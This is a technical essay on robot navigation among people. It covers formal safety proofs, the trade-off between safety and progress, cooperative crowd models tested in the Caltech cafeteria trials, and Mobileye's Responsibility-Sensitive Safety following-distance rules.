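Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking and A its maximum acceleration. The first term is its braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle could come towards it while it brakes. The rest covers the reaction time, when the robot may still be speeding up, and the extra braking this makes necessary. Suppose that v and V are 1 metre per second, A and b are 1 metre per second squared, and ε is 0.05 seconds. The robot then needs 1.7 metres, compared with 0.6 metres if obstacles never move. (The paper's table of distances for moving obstacles repeats the figures for stationary ones, evidently by mistake.)

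The theorem is that in every run of the loop, a moving robot's distance from every obstacle is greater than zero. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that a moving robot is more than v²/2b + Vv/b from every obstacle, so it can still stop in time. Because V, b and the other quantities remain symbols, one proof covers all their values. Further theorems allow for bounded errors in the robot's measured position and speed, for weakened brakes, and for obstacles that change course between the robot's decisions.

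The paper also calculates how fast such a robot may go. With the values above, and 1.25 metres to the nearest obstacle in a corridor, its top speed is 1.48 metres per second if nothing moves and 0.77 if obstacles can move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, the corresponding speeds are 0.61 and 0.12.

A more responsive robot, with A and b at 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, may pass through the same doorway at 0.63 metres per second if nothing moves. If obstacles can move at 2 metres per second, its permitted speed is zero, because the formula requires 0.42 metres of clearance before it may start moving. The basic model assigns all obstacles the same top speed, so the robot must treat even the door frame as able to move that fast. A later theorem lets each obstacle have its own top speed, which solves the problem for the frame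 but not for a person standing beside the door.

Passive safety can also stop a robot when driving on would be better. If somebody is close behind it, the distance rule may forbid a new curve, even one that leads away from them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove another version, in which the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see and must be able to stop within the area it can see. Anyone outside its view is responsible for not running into it. Mitsch and colleagues consider this version suitable for structured places such as roads with lanes, but its guarantee doesn't cover a person who approaches from behind.

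None of these theorems covers a person who moves faster than V. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor, generated from the verified model, that checks whether the model allows each new measurement. If it doesn't, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping. Stopping can therefore also be the response to a wrong assumption. But if a person has already exceeded V, the robot may not stop in time.

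### A crowded kerb

A car is driving along a street with people standing all along the kerb, w metres to the side of its path. It must be able to stand still before anyone on the kerb could be in that path. A person who moves at v_person gets there in w/v_person seconds. The car takes T seconds to react and then v/b seconds to brake from speed v. It can keep its promise only if T + v/b is no more than w/v_person, so

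v ≤ b(w/v_person − T)

This matches one of the conditions that Mitsch and colleagues verified, in which the robot measures an obstacle's distance from its path rather than from itself, for a robot that holds its speed during the reaction time. With w = 2 metres, b = 6 metres per second squared and T = 0.5 seconds, the limits are:

| Fastest person the car must allow for | Time to reach the path | Time left for braking | Car's speed limit | Clearance needed to drive at 50 km/h |
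|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.5 m/s | 1.33 s | 0.83 s | 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4.2 m |
| Jogger, 3 m/s | 0.67 s | 0.17 s | 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 8.4 m |
| Runner, 4 m/s | 0.5 s | none | 0 | 11.3 m |

Better brakes don't help against the runner, who reaches the car's path before braking starts, but a faster reaction does. If T is 0.2 seconds, the car may drive at 1.8 metres per second. A car passing a single person only has to crawl for a few metres, but in this crowd there is always somebody just ahead of the bumper, so the car has to keep crawling.

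The car in this example crawls or stands still even though nobody has stepped off the kerb. Human drivers pass crowded bus stops at 30 kilometres per hour and accept that they couldn't stop for someone who bolted into the road.

### Why a parked robot passes the test

The passive safety theorem has the form "if the robot is moving, it isn't touching anyone". A parked robot always satisfies this. The verified robot may always brake or stay put, so the theorem also covers a robot that never leaves its charging station. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a controller can be trivially safe if it will "just never move". Their safety proofs also allow a maximum acceleration of zero, so they hold for a robot whose engine doesn't work.

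Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* or progress properties, which require that something good eventually does. A recording of one collision is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a progress property that has no deadline, because a robot that has waited for an hour might still set off. Proving one property doesn't prove the other, so a designer who wants the robot to arrive has to state and prove that requirement separately.

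Four of the fifteen theorems deal with progress, and their assumptions are much stronger. In the simplest one, the robot drives to a point on a straight line with no obstacles. Its engine must work, and the goal area must be long enough for the robot to stop inside. Under these assumptions, at least one run reaches the goal area and no run overshoots it.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a theorem about a robot crossing the path of a moving obstacle. They assume that the obstacle travels along a straight line, never turns back and never drops below a minimum speed V_min, so it can't stop in the crossing. The theorem states that at least one run takes the robot across. In their logic, a run includes the obstacle's choices as well as the robot's, so the theorem would hold even if the robot could cross only when the obstacle moved favourably.

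They also prove versions with a deadline, which cover every run. For the robot to reach a waypoint on time in every run, it can no longer be allowed to brake or stay put unconditionally. At the crossing, the deadline has to include the longest time the obstacle could take to get there, which is its distance from the crossing divided by its minimum speed, V_min. An obstacle 10 metres away may take 20 seconds if V_min is 0.5 metres per second, and 200 seconds if it is 0.05. If V_min is zero, no deadline is long enough.

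It is therefore impossible to prove that a robot will make progress if a person is free to block its way forever. If the only route to the goal is a doorway and somebody stands in it, a robot that may not touch anyone while moving can't get through, whatever its controller. The statement "the robot reaches its goal whatever people do" is false, so a better theorem prover couldn't prove it. Extra doorways may not help either. Mitsch and colleagues describe an obstacle that moves to block each new path as soon as the robot replans, as in the Isaacs game but with blocking instead of catching.

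A progress proof needs an assumption about how people choose to behave, for example that they may stand in the way for a while but will eventually move on. The safety proof needs no such assumption, so a designer can in principle treat people as adversaries in the safety proof and as reasonable in the progress proof. Mistaken assumptions are also much more serious in the safety proof. If people don't move on, the robot waits, but if they move faster than V, somebody may get hurt.

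The two sets of assumptions are hard to separate in practice. The controller that Mitsch and colleagues use at the crossing lets the robot keep its speed if an obstacle moving at V_min or faster will have cleared the way in time. If the obstacle stops in the crossing, the robot may already be too close to brake, so safety depends on an assumption made for the sake of progress.

Assuming that people are reasonable may also not be enough to prove that the robot will make progress. The car at the kerb can be stuck even when everyone behaves perfectly, because its safety check depends on what they could do. A proof of progress requires the safety check to leave the robot at least one useful move, which a frozen robot doesn't have.

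### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback has to leave the system somewhere it can remain. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, and Bouraine and colleagues mention circling as its counterpart to braking. A ground robot can stop, but it might do so on a railway track, in the middle of a junction or just beyond a blind bend. Driverless cars have stalled in live traffic. Mitsch and colleagues write that passive safety lets a robot "go kamikaze" by stopping where others can no longer avoid it. If a robot on a railway track can't get off it and an approaching train can't brake in time, the robot is in an inevitable collision state, although it still counts as passively safe.

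One remedy is to accept a braking manoeuvre as a fallback only if it ends in a suitable place. The robot then must not drive on to a tram track unless it is certain to get off again, and people could block its way. Suppose a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second needs four seconds to clear the track. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 6 metres. Anyone within about 6 metres of the spot where the robot would leave the track could get there first and block it, while somebody else blocks the way back. Under a worst-case model, the robot can set off only when that area is empty, so next to a busy tram stop it may wait all day.

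## Why better prediction is not enough and what cooperation adds

The robot at the tram stop waits because its safety check accounts for everything people could do to block it. Trautman and Krause argued that even a robot that nobody wants to block, and that predicts exactly where everyone will walk, will freeze once the room is full enough. Their argument applies when the robot's planner assumes that people walk the same paths whatever the robot does.

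### The argument from perfect prediction

In his thesis, Trautman starts from the average cost J(r | z) defined earlier and gives the planner an oracle that knows each person's true future path, h̄₁ to h̄ₙ. All the probability then falls on one outcome, so the average reduces to

J(r) = c(r, h̄₁, …, h̄ₙ)

Each person who enters the room adds a collision penalty to some of the robot's candidate paths and removes none, so the lowest total penalty among those paths can't fall. Because the floor stays the same size, people's paths eventually cover all of it as the number of people grows. Every candidate path then collides with someone, and the lowest total penalty rises without limit.

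Trautman then brings uncertainty back and argues that it can only raise the cost, because a planner that doesn't know where people will go has to spread the risk of collision over more of the floor. Strictly, this is true on average and not in every case. With the oracle, the planner can pick the best path for each outcome separately. Without it, the planner must pick one path for all the outcomes together, so

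min over r of E[c(r, h)] ≥ E[min over r of c(r, h)]

where E is the average over what people might do. On a particular day the uncertain planner may underestimate the cost. Over many days, better prediction can bring the cost down to the oracle's level but no lower, and in a full enough room the oracle's cost is already too high.

The argument doesn't include a figure for how full that is, but the random-scatter formula used earlier gives a rough idea. With perfect prediction, each person blocks only a disc of radius R = 0.5 metres, which doesn't grow with time. At 0.55 people per square metre, 65% of the floor is open, both now and two seconds from now. At 1 person per square metre, 46% is open. According to percolation theory, the mathematics of connected gaps, routes across a large floor disappear when the open share falls to about a third, which here happens at about 1.4 people per square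 metre.

This describes only one moment. Gaps close as people walk, and may do so before a slow robot can reach them. A few people side by side can also fill a corridor at a much lower density. Still, the planners in the trials described below had trouble at well under 1 person per square metre, so imperfect prediction was probably part of the cause.

### What the argument leaves open

The whole argument depends on holding people's predicted paths, h̄₁ to h̄ₙ, fixed while the planner tries different robot paths r. If people react to the robot, no single set of predicted paths is correct for every r, so the oracle would have to supply a different set for each. In some of those sets, someone would have opened a gap for the robot. A model of cooperation therefore also improves prediction, because it predicts how people's paths change with the robot's.

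Trautman accepts that ordinary prediction works in sparse crowds, and there is recent evidence that prediction helps. *Multi-Transmotion* (2024) added a learned predictor to a simple navigation method in a simulated crowd, and the collision rate fell from 1.93% to 0.39% while journey time fell slightly. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026) simulated a guide robot in a Turin museum, using recorded visitor movements. Its planner forecast where congestion would build up and reordered the tour accordingly, which shortened the tours and reduced navigation failures. In the simulations of *CoCoNav* (2026), a planner that reacted only to current observations let people walk onto its path, while one that predicted the space they would occupy started to move aside early.

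*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* describes freezing as short-sightedness, in which the robot halts because every path seems to cross somebody at the current instant. Looking ahead solves this, since the person in the way will often have left by the time the robot arrives. But it doesn't help when the robot correctly predicts that its way will be blocked unless somebody moves.

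Once a planner has a basic forecast, refining it seems to help much less. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) compared a neural network's predictions with the assumption that everyone keeps walking at a constant velocity. Both were tested with the same controller on a robot balancing on a ball, in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. With three cooperative walkers, the average prediction error was 0.26 metres for the network and 0.39 for the constant-velocity assumption, but the robot was no safer or faster with the network. The 0.26 figure slightly overstates the network's accuracy because it comes from 20 sampled predictions. With a single sample the error was 0.36 metres, and when one walker was told to walk straight ahead regardless of the robot, the constant-velocity assumption was more accurate.

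*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) also found that adding prediction had a limited effect on most objective measures of pedestrian safety, although some participants thought the robot moved more smoothly. Its predictions also assumed constant velocity.

The largest of these experiments is by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. Eighty people, working in pairs, built towers of blocks at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between the tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements. Productivity was no higher with the versions that predicted more accurately; if anything, people and the team as a whole got slightly less done. Teams got more done with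 the version that did not perceive people at all than with either version that had a cooperative model, presumably because people went around it. Stratton and colleagues think average position error is a poor measure. A forecast that underestimates somebody's speed may lead the robot to pull out in front of them, while another with the same average error may do no harm.

### Three ways to model the crowd

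Trautman compares three probability distributions, which differ in who has priority. The usual one, p(h | z), predicts people's paths h from the observations z and leaves the robot out. This gives people priority, and the robot has to fit in around them.

Another possible model is p(h | z, r), which makes people's paths depend on the robot's path r. If the designer assumes that everyone will give way, the planner can treat any route as clear. Trautman calls such a robot "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. The fault is in the assumption, since the same formula could also describe people who hold their course or deliberately walk into the robot. A worst-case model also makes people's paths depend on the robot's, but it uses a list of possible reactions instead of probabilities.

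Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, built a robot that could ask people to give way by beeping. They trained it in simulation with a penalty for beeping too often, since a crowd that keeps moving aside may run out of space. With 20 simulated pedestrians, it reached its goal in 91% of runs, against 70% for an earlier learned planner. It never ran out of time, while the earlier planner did in 12% of runs. But with 10 or 15 pedestrians, it collided nearly twice as often as the earlier planner. The simulation also made pedestrians move away from a beep, and real ones might not.

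Trautman prefers a joint distribution, p(r, h | z), over the paths of the robot and the people around it. The model treats the robot as another walker with no special priority, and it assigns low probability to any combination of paths in which two walkers come too close.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's *interacting Gaussian processes* are a way to write down this joint distribution. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here each curve is one person's path, and the settings, learned from recorded walkers, determine how smooth and how straight the paths tend to be. The model starts with a separate distribution for each walker and multiplies them all by an interaction term ψ:

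p(r, h₁, …, hₙ | z) = (1/Z) ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) p(r | z) p(h₁ | z) … p(hₙ | z)

The constant Z makes the total probability 1. The interaction term is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, s sets how far the safety margin reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. With α = 0.99 and s = 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are in the same place, 0.40 when they are half a metre apart, and 0.87 at 1 metre. By 2 metres it is almost 1, so distant people have almost no effect on each other.

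Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, their centres 0.6 metres apart, and the robot is heading for the point midway between them. To keep the arithmetic short, replace the gradual penalty for closeness with a hard limit, so that the robot's centre must stay at least 0.5 metres from each of theirs. If the people ignore the robot, it has to swerve 0.8 metres to get around them. If they make room, each has to step only 0.2 metres aside. Assume that the sideways positions of the people and the robot each follow a normal distribution around their preferred lines, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The probability density of a sideways step x is then proportional to exp(−2x²). Two steps of 0.2 metres give exp(−0.16) and one swerve of 0.8 metres gives exp(−1.28), so under this model the people are about three times as likely to make room as the robot is to swerve. The robot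 therefore keeps going straight, and if the model is right, the people step aside to let it through.

The standard deviations also determine how far each one moves. Suppose the robot meets one person head-on and they need half a metre between them to pass. If both are equally flexible, each moves 0.25 metres. If the person's standard deviation is half the robot's, the robot moves 0.4 metres and the person moves 0.1 metres.

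Each time it replans, the robot searches for the most probable combination of its own path and the paths of the people around it, then follows its part. This cooperative planner picks the outcome that suits everybody, with a penalty for how unusual that outcome would be, whereas a worst-case planner would look for the most harmful one. The cooperative approach is rather optimistic. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the prediction is correct, though they presume it is not.

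The planner protects people by updating its prediction as it observes them. If someone hasn't seen the robot or doesn't care to move, the observations increasingly contradict the expectation that they will make way, and the planner steers around them. Trautman reports seeing this in the cafeteria. But it works only if the evidence arrives while the robot still has room to turn, and the model doesn't guarantee that.

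An extended version of the model adds people's likely goals. Trautman and colleagues divided the cafeteria floor into a grid, recorded where people lingered, and grouped the busy cells into destinations such as the pizza counter. They then estimated how often people go from one destination to another and how long the trip takes. This improves predictions for each person, but somebody has to collect data in that room beforehand.

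### The cafeteria trials

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in Caltech's student cafeteria over about three months. A small wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the middle of the lunchtime crowd, with five to thirty people present. Nobody told the diners what to do, though signs at the doors warned them about filming and a robot. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, diners hardly noticed the original robot, so the team enlarged it to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

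The researchers attempted about 800 runs and collected data on 488, including 85 in which a human drove the robot by remote control. The non-cooperative planner used the same individual predictions, including goals, as the extended cooperative planner, but had no interaction term, so comparing them isolates the effect of modelling cooperation fairly well.

The researchers couldn't let the robot hit anybody, so they counted a run as unsafe if an operator, walking within a few metres of the robot, had to make an emergency stop. The operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The results below are ordered from the sparsest crowds to the densest. Trautman and colleagues report that the sparsest group had no unsafe runs but don't give its counts, so the counts here are the totals minus those of the other groups.

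| Density group | Non-cooperative: unsafe runs | Basic cooperative: unsafe runs | Cooperative with goals: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sparsest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (densest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
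| All runs | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

Trautman and colleagues conclude from the total counts that modelling cooperation improves safety by a factor of up to 3.3. That overstates the effect, because the planners didn't face the same crowds. The three groups with the sparsest crowds account for 69% of the extended cooperative planner's runs, but only 41% of the non-cooperative planner's. If the cooperative planners had met the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative planner and kept their own failure rate in each group, about 32% of runs would have been unsafe with goals and 42% without. The improvement would then be a factor of 2 with goals and 1.5 without. This is still a large effect, and the cooperative planner with goals did better in every group from the second to the sixth.

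Modelling cooperation let the robot drive safely in denser crowds, but only up to a limit. In the two densest groups, above about 0.8 people per square metre, 31 of the 35 runs were unsafe, regardless of which of the three planners was driving. People at that density stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, and human drivers also found it extremely hard to steer the robot through them.

The non-cooperative planner failed mostly because it kept too far from people. It found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls of the test area, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid contact. This is the evasive form of freezing. The cooperative planner drove into the crowd, and people made room. When its way was blocked, it turned on the spot while it looked for another route, so it never stood completely still, and diners could see that it was still on its way somewhere. Some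 of its success may be due to this signal rather than to the probability model.

The operator's presence is a more serious problem, because people give way to a robot more readily when somebody is walking beside it. Trautman and colleagues concede that this probably influenced the results. They tried to keep conditions the same for every planner, but a planner that relies on people making room benefits most when they give way more readily. The operator also had to judge whether anyone was "making progress" towards avoiding a collision, and the team was testing its own method.

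### The result that bears on worst-case planners

None of these planners modelled people as adversaries. The non-cooperative planner used probabilities and didn't guard against the most harmful thing a person might do, so its failures are evidence against ignoring people's reactions, but not direct evidence against worst-case models. Trautman and colleagues left out planners based on inevitable collision states because, they argued, these apply only where the future is known exactly.

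Of the planners in the cafeteria, a simple reactive one came closest to worst-case planning. It drove straight towards the goal and adjusted only its speed, up to 0.3 metres per second. Ten times a second it predicted people's positions half a second ahead, which is how long the robot needed to stop from full speed. It then chose the fastest speed that kept the chance of collision within a set threshold. The team set the threshold to be as aggressive as possible while keeping the robot "always safe". Like a safety filter that brakes as its fallback, the planner would not exceed its safety limit to make more progress.

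The reactive robot had no unsafe runs, but its crossing times rose faster and faster as the crowd grew denser. The extended cooperative planner's times stayed close to a human driver's at most densities. Above 0.55 people per square metre, the reactive robot stopped moving forward and in effect waited for the lunch crowd to leave.

A robot verified against worst-case human motion would have stopped sooner. Under the passive safety condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved, a robot with these figures needs about 1 metre of clearance all round to keep driving at 0.3 metres per second, if people may walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. With people scattered at random at 0.55 per square metre, it would have that clearance about 2% of the time, and even at 0.2 per square metre, only about a quarter of the time.

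The reactive planner could not steer and also ignored people's reactions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the waiting came from the strict safety condition. It does show how much waiting the combination caused at a density that human drivers managed, though with some difficulty.

### Tests on recorded and simulated crowds

Field trials are slow and expensive, so most later comparisons use recordings. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, took film of a busy street scene, deleted one pedestrian at a time, and gave the planner that person's start and destination. The deleted pedestrian's path shows that a route exists and provides a human path to compare with the planner's. In 5% of 181 short runs, the cooperative planner, a newer version of interacting Gaussian processes, came closer to a pedestrian than any two people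 in the film had come to each other. A standard reactive planner did so in 24% of runs, and in 48% it took a path more than a quarter longer than the human's. The cooperative planner took such a detour in 1% of runs.

When a planner is tested by putting the robot in place of one pedestrian in a recorded crowd, the other people can't react to the robot. This seems unfair to a planner that expects them to make room. But the recording also helps the robot, because the other people had already adjusted their paths to the pedestrian it replaces, and the gap they left is still there.

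In the same study, Trautman and Patel used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to train a planner in five simulated settings. After training in a dense corridor, it froze, and in 71% of runs its path was more than a quarter longer than the human's. After training in a sparse corridor, it was unsafe in 21% of runs. They blame unrealistic simulated people for some of the good results that others report. One of their own weaker planners had no collisions in a popular simulator because the simulated pedestrians gave way too readily, but it was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings.

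Game theory offers a less optimistic account of cooperation. In *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that earlier joint models treat the robot and crowd as one team with one objective. In their model, each walker has their own objective, which is to keep the risk of collision low and stay close to the path they wanted. The planner looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The strategies are *mixed*, which means each is a probability distribution over paths, so the robot doesn't count on anybody stepping aside in exactly the predicted way.

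On 33 recorded episodes with an average of 44 pedestrians, the equilibrium planner had one collision and never froze. The route planner it builds on had 37 collisions when used alone. Freezing does little to distinguish the methods tested, since each of the others froze at most once, including one that ignored pedestrians and collided with them 64 times. In a simulation with five pedestrians, the equilibrium planner collided in 18% of runs, compared with 15% for the best learned planner and none for reciprocal collision avoidance. Reciprocal collision avoidance had an advantage because the simulated pedestrians followed the same rules. It was also the slowest of the three, at 10.1 seconds against 8.3 for the equilibrium planner.

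Sun and colleagues also sent a four-legged robot through groups of 4 to 10 real people ten times, and it never collided or froze. They present these runs as a demonstration rather than a measurement.

### Among real people in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners have been tested for far longer among real pedestrians, mostly in thinner crowds than the cafeteria's. Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, drove a robot for 6.73 kilometres around a Munich university campus. Its planner computes the robot's path together with the reactions of the two people it would otherwise collide with soonest. Human supervisors took over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers were on pavements, and Samavi and colleagues attribute the high rate there to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. On average, only two or three people were in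 view, and the team had not yet run any other planner on the same routes.

*HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 crossings of a science museum on a public holiday, often among about ten visitors, with no collisions and no freezing. For safety, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors met a person walking with a robot. The supervisor's presence was probably a stronger influence than the operator's in the cafeteria.

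*Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports a learned planner that succeeded in 95% of long simulated runs through an office, compared with 33% to 75% for three older learned planners. The planner was also tested on a real robot in places including a subway station, a shopping mall and an outdoor gym. People at the gym often blocked the robot's path, and it coped by turning aside to let them pass rather than expecting them to yield.

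Robots that forecast cooperative movement can still show the hesitation and wall-hugging seen in the cafeteria, even with only three people in a furnished room. *CoopUQ* (2026) tested such robots in 48 trials across four everyday settings, with one to three pedestrians. Runs that exceeded the time limit did so mainly because the robot was cautious, slowing down or shuffling back and forth among tables, sofas and people who kept walking nearby. When pedestrians surrounded it, it sometimes hit a wall.

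A cooperative planner may also choose a bad route before cooperation matters. In *Finding the Easy Way Through*, Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) point out that such planners resolve the next encounter well but plan little beyond it, so they can miss an easier channel through the crowd. They added a separate step that finds gaps further ahead and steers the cooperative planner towards them, which usually makes the path slightly longer.

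### Pace, and how much people really give way

All these models need some estimate of how willing people are to move aside. In their paper on pacing mismatch, Sun and colleagues call this willingness *flexibility* and measure it by how widely a person's possible paths spread around their preferred path. They argue that a wrong estimate makes a robot too timid or too pushy long before a crowd is dense enough to stop it. In the doorway example, a robot that predicts first and then plans dodges a pedestrian who would have shared the door.

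They then let the robot plan both paths together but keep the pedestrian's flexibility at the value it had in open space. The robot makes the opposite mistake. It predicts that the pedestrian will slow down before the door and then dash through the gap, and plans a similar dash for itself. The robot and pedestrian pass through side by side only when the model lets the flexibility of both change as they approach the door.

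This criticism applies to interacting Gaussian processes, which treat each person's flexibility as independent of the encounter. The weakness is probably real, but the evidence is one worked example on a computer. That isn't enough to establish Sun and colleagues' claim that solving the problem requires flexibility to change.

In the block-tower experiment, Stratton and colleagues measured how much people gave way. Their score is positive when somebody moves to avoid a collision, zero when they keep their course, and negative when they move further into the conflict. At the University of Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 towards people, and people scored −0.04 towards the robot. In Toulouse, the figures were 0.18 and 0.02. People gave way less than the robot in both places, and in Michigan on average they did nothing to help. The planner that assumed equal cooperation caused more discomfort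 than one that treated people as stationary.

These people were busy and had to reach particular tables in a cramped space, whereas a diner crossing a cafeteria can easily move half a step aside. The robots also differed in size. The Michigan robot was slim and weighed 24.5 kilograms, while the Toulouse robot weighed 227. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the small robot easy to ignore, though they can't separate the effect of its size from differences between the two groups of participants. Trautman and colleagues had the same problem in the cafeteria before they made their robot bulkier and gave it a hat.

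If willingness to give way varies this much, the ranking of planners will vary too. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 7,488 simulated encounters with three kinds of robot: one that avoids people at the last moment, one that pulls over early, and one that shares the work of avoiding a collision. Changing only whether 202 invented pedestrians were in a hurry reversed 8.6% of the pairwise rankings by the robot's travel time and 22.4% of those by pedestrian delay. A language model supplied the pedestrians' attitudes, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets, but the results still show that a planner can do well in one test crowd and worse in another.

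A cooperative model can be wrong about a particular person, and it doesn't guarantee safety when it is. Samavi and colleagues note that other interactive planners add a separate safety filter to prevent collisions, but that the filter can conflict with the planner and make the robot oscillate. Their own planner considers only collision-free joint plans, but these stay collision-free only if people react as its model predicts. A filter that guarded against every possible human action would keep the robot out of the gap its plan depends on, so a designer who wants the robot to use such gaps with a safety guarantee has to decide which human actions the filter can ignore.

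## Limits on human behaviour taken from physics and traffic rules

Traffic law forbids drivers from reversing along a motorway or running a red light, and physics prevents them from braking harder than their tyres allow. A designer can exclude actions outside such limits and have the car plan for the worst of those that remain. The car can then move in traffic that would otherwise freeze it, but its safety guarantee no longer holds if someone takes an excluded action.

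### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known scheme of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces RSS with the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars on every side. The car's planner can't stop a neighbour from steering into it, and forbidding the car from entering that situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". The paper therefore gives up the goal of never being in a collision. Instead, an RSS car should never cause one, and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

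This is based on the legal *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers meet it by making assumptions about how badly others might behave, because they could not drive if they prepared for everything. RSS puts numbers on those assumptions and organises them under five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, and take care where its view is limited. It must also avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

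Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test driving alone would take too long. They estimate that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours takes about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software means starting again. They also call their reading of the law "sound" when it agrees with how people interpret the law, which differs from the soundness of a verifier.

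### The following distance

The simplest RSS rule covers one car behind another in a single lane. The gap between them must be at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and may still be accelerating at up to a during that time. After that it brakes at b_own or harder. The front car brakes at b_lead at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

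Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_own = 4 and b_lead = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car may cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before it brakes, and it then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be about 65 metres.

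The table shows the gap under other assumptions. It also shows how many cars per hour could pass in one lane if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required distance.

| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Gap if b_own = 4 m/s² | Cars per hour | Gap if b_own = 6 m/s² | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1,970 | 14 m | 3,960 |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m | 1,600 | 22 m | 2,720 |
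| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1,440 | 27 m | 2,290 |
| Instant stop | 65 m | 1,030 | 47 m | 1,400 |

With b_own at 4, ruling out the instant stop increases the number of cars that can use the lane by more than half. The shorter gap is also easier to keep, because other drivers are likely to move into a 65-metre one, and the RSS car then has to drop back.

The proof is by induction. The rear car sets off with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of d_min ensures that it can't reach the front car in that time. If it has stopped, it must wait until the gap is safe before moving off, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this proof in KeYmaera X, a successor to the program that Mitsch and colleagues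 used for ground robots.

An RSS car can also deal with its neighbours one at a time. Each neighbour's position and speed limit the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. Several people together could trap the indoor robots described earlier, because those robots checked each person separately. RSS avoids this by giving each neighbour duties too, so a car can brake for the one in front without having to allow for the one behind.

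The 40-metre gap doesn't cover a front car that stops faster than the formula allows, for example by hitting a stationary lorry. If the front car stops instantly and the rear car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the rear car hits it at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h. A rear car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops with more than 2 metres to spare, and the fifth rule requires it to try. The guarantee also excludes crashes in which somebody drives into the RSS car from behind or from the side.

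### Blame in place of collisions

RSS is concerned with who would be to blame for a collision rather than whether the car will be in one. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a driver who follows a rule of this kind must never be to blame, and at least one party must be to blame for every accident. Without the second condition, a rule could permit any collision by leaving nobody to blame. Together, the conditions imply that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rule, since any collision would mean that somebody had broken it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this outcome "utopia".

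The change matters most for pedestrians. The car at the crowded kerb in the earlier example had to crawl or stand still because people could step into its path. RSS gives cars priority on some roads with pavements, and there the car may drive at normal speed and assume that people will stay on the pavement. It must brake if somebody steps out while it can still stop, but under RSS it isn't responsible for hitting someone who steps out too late for that.

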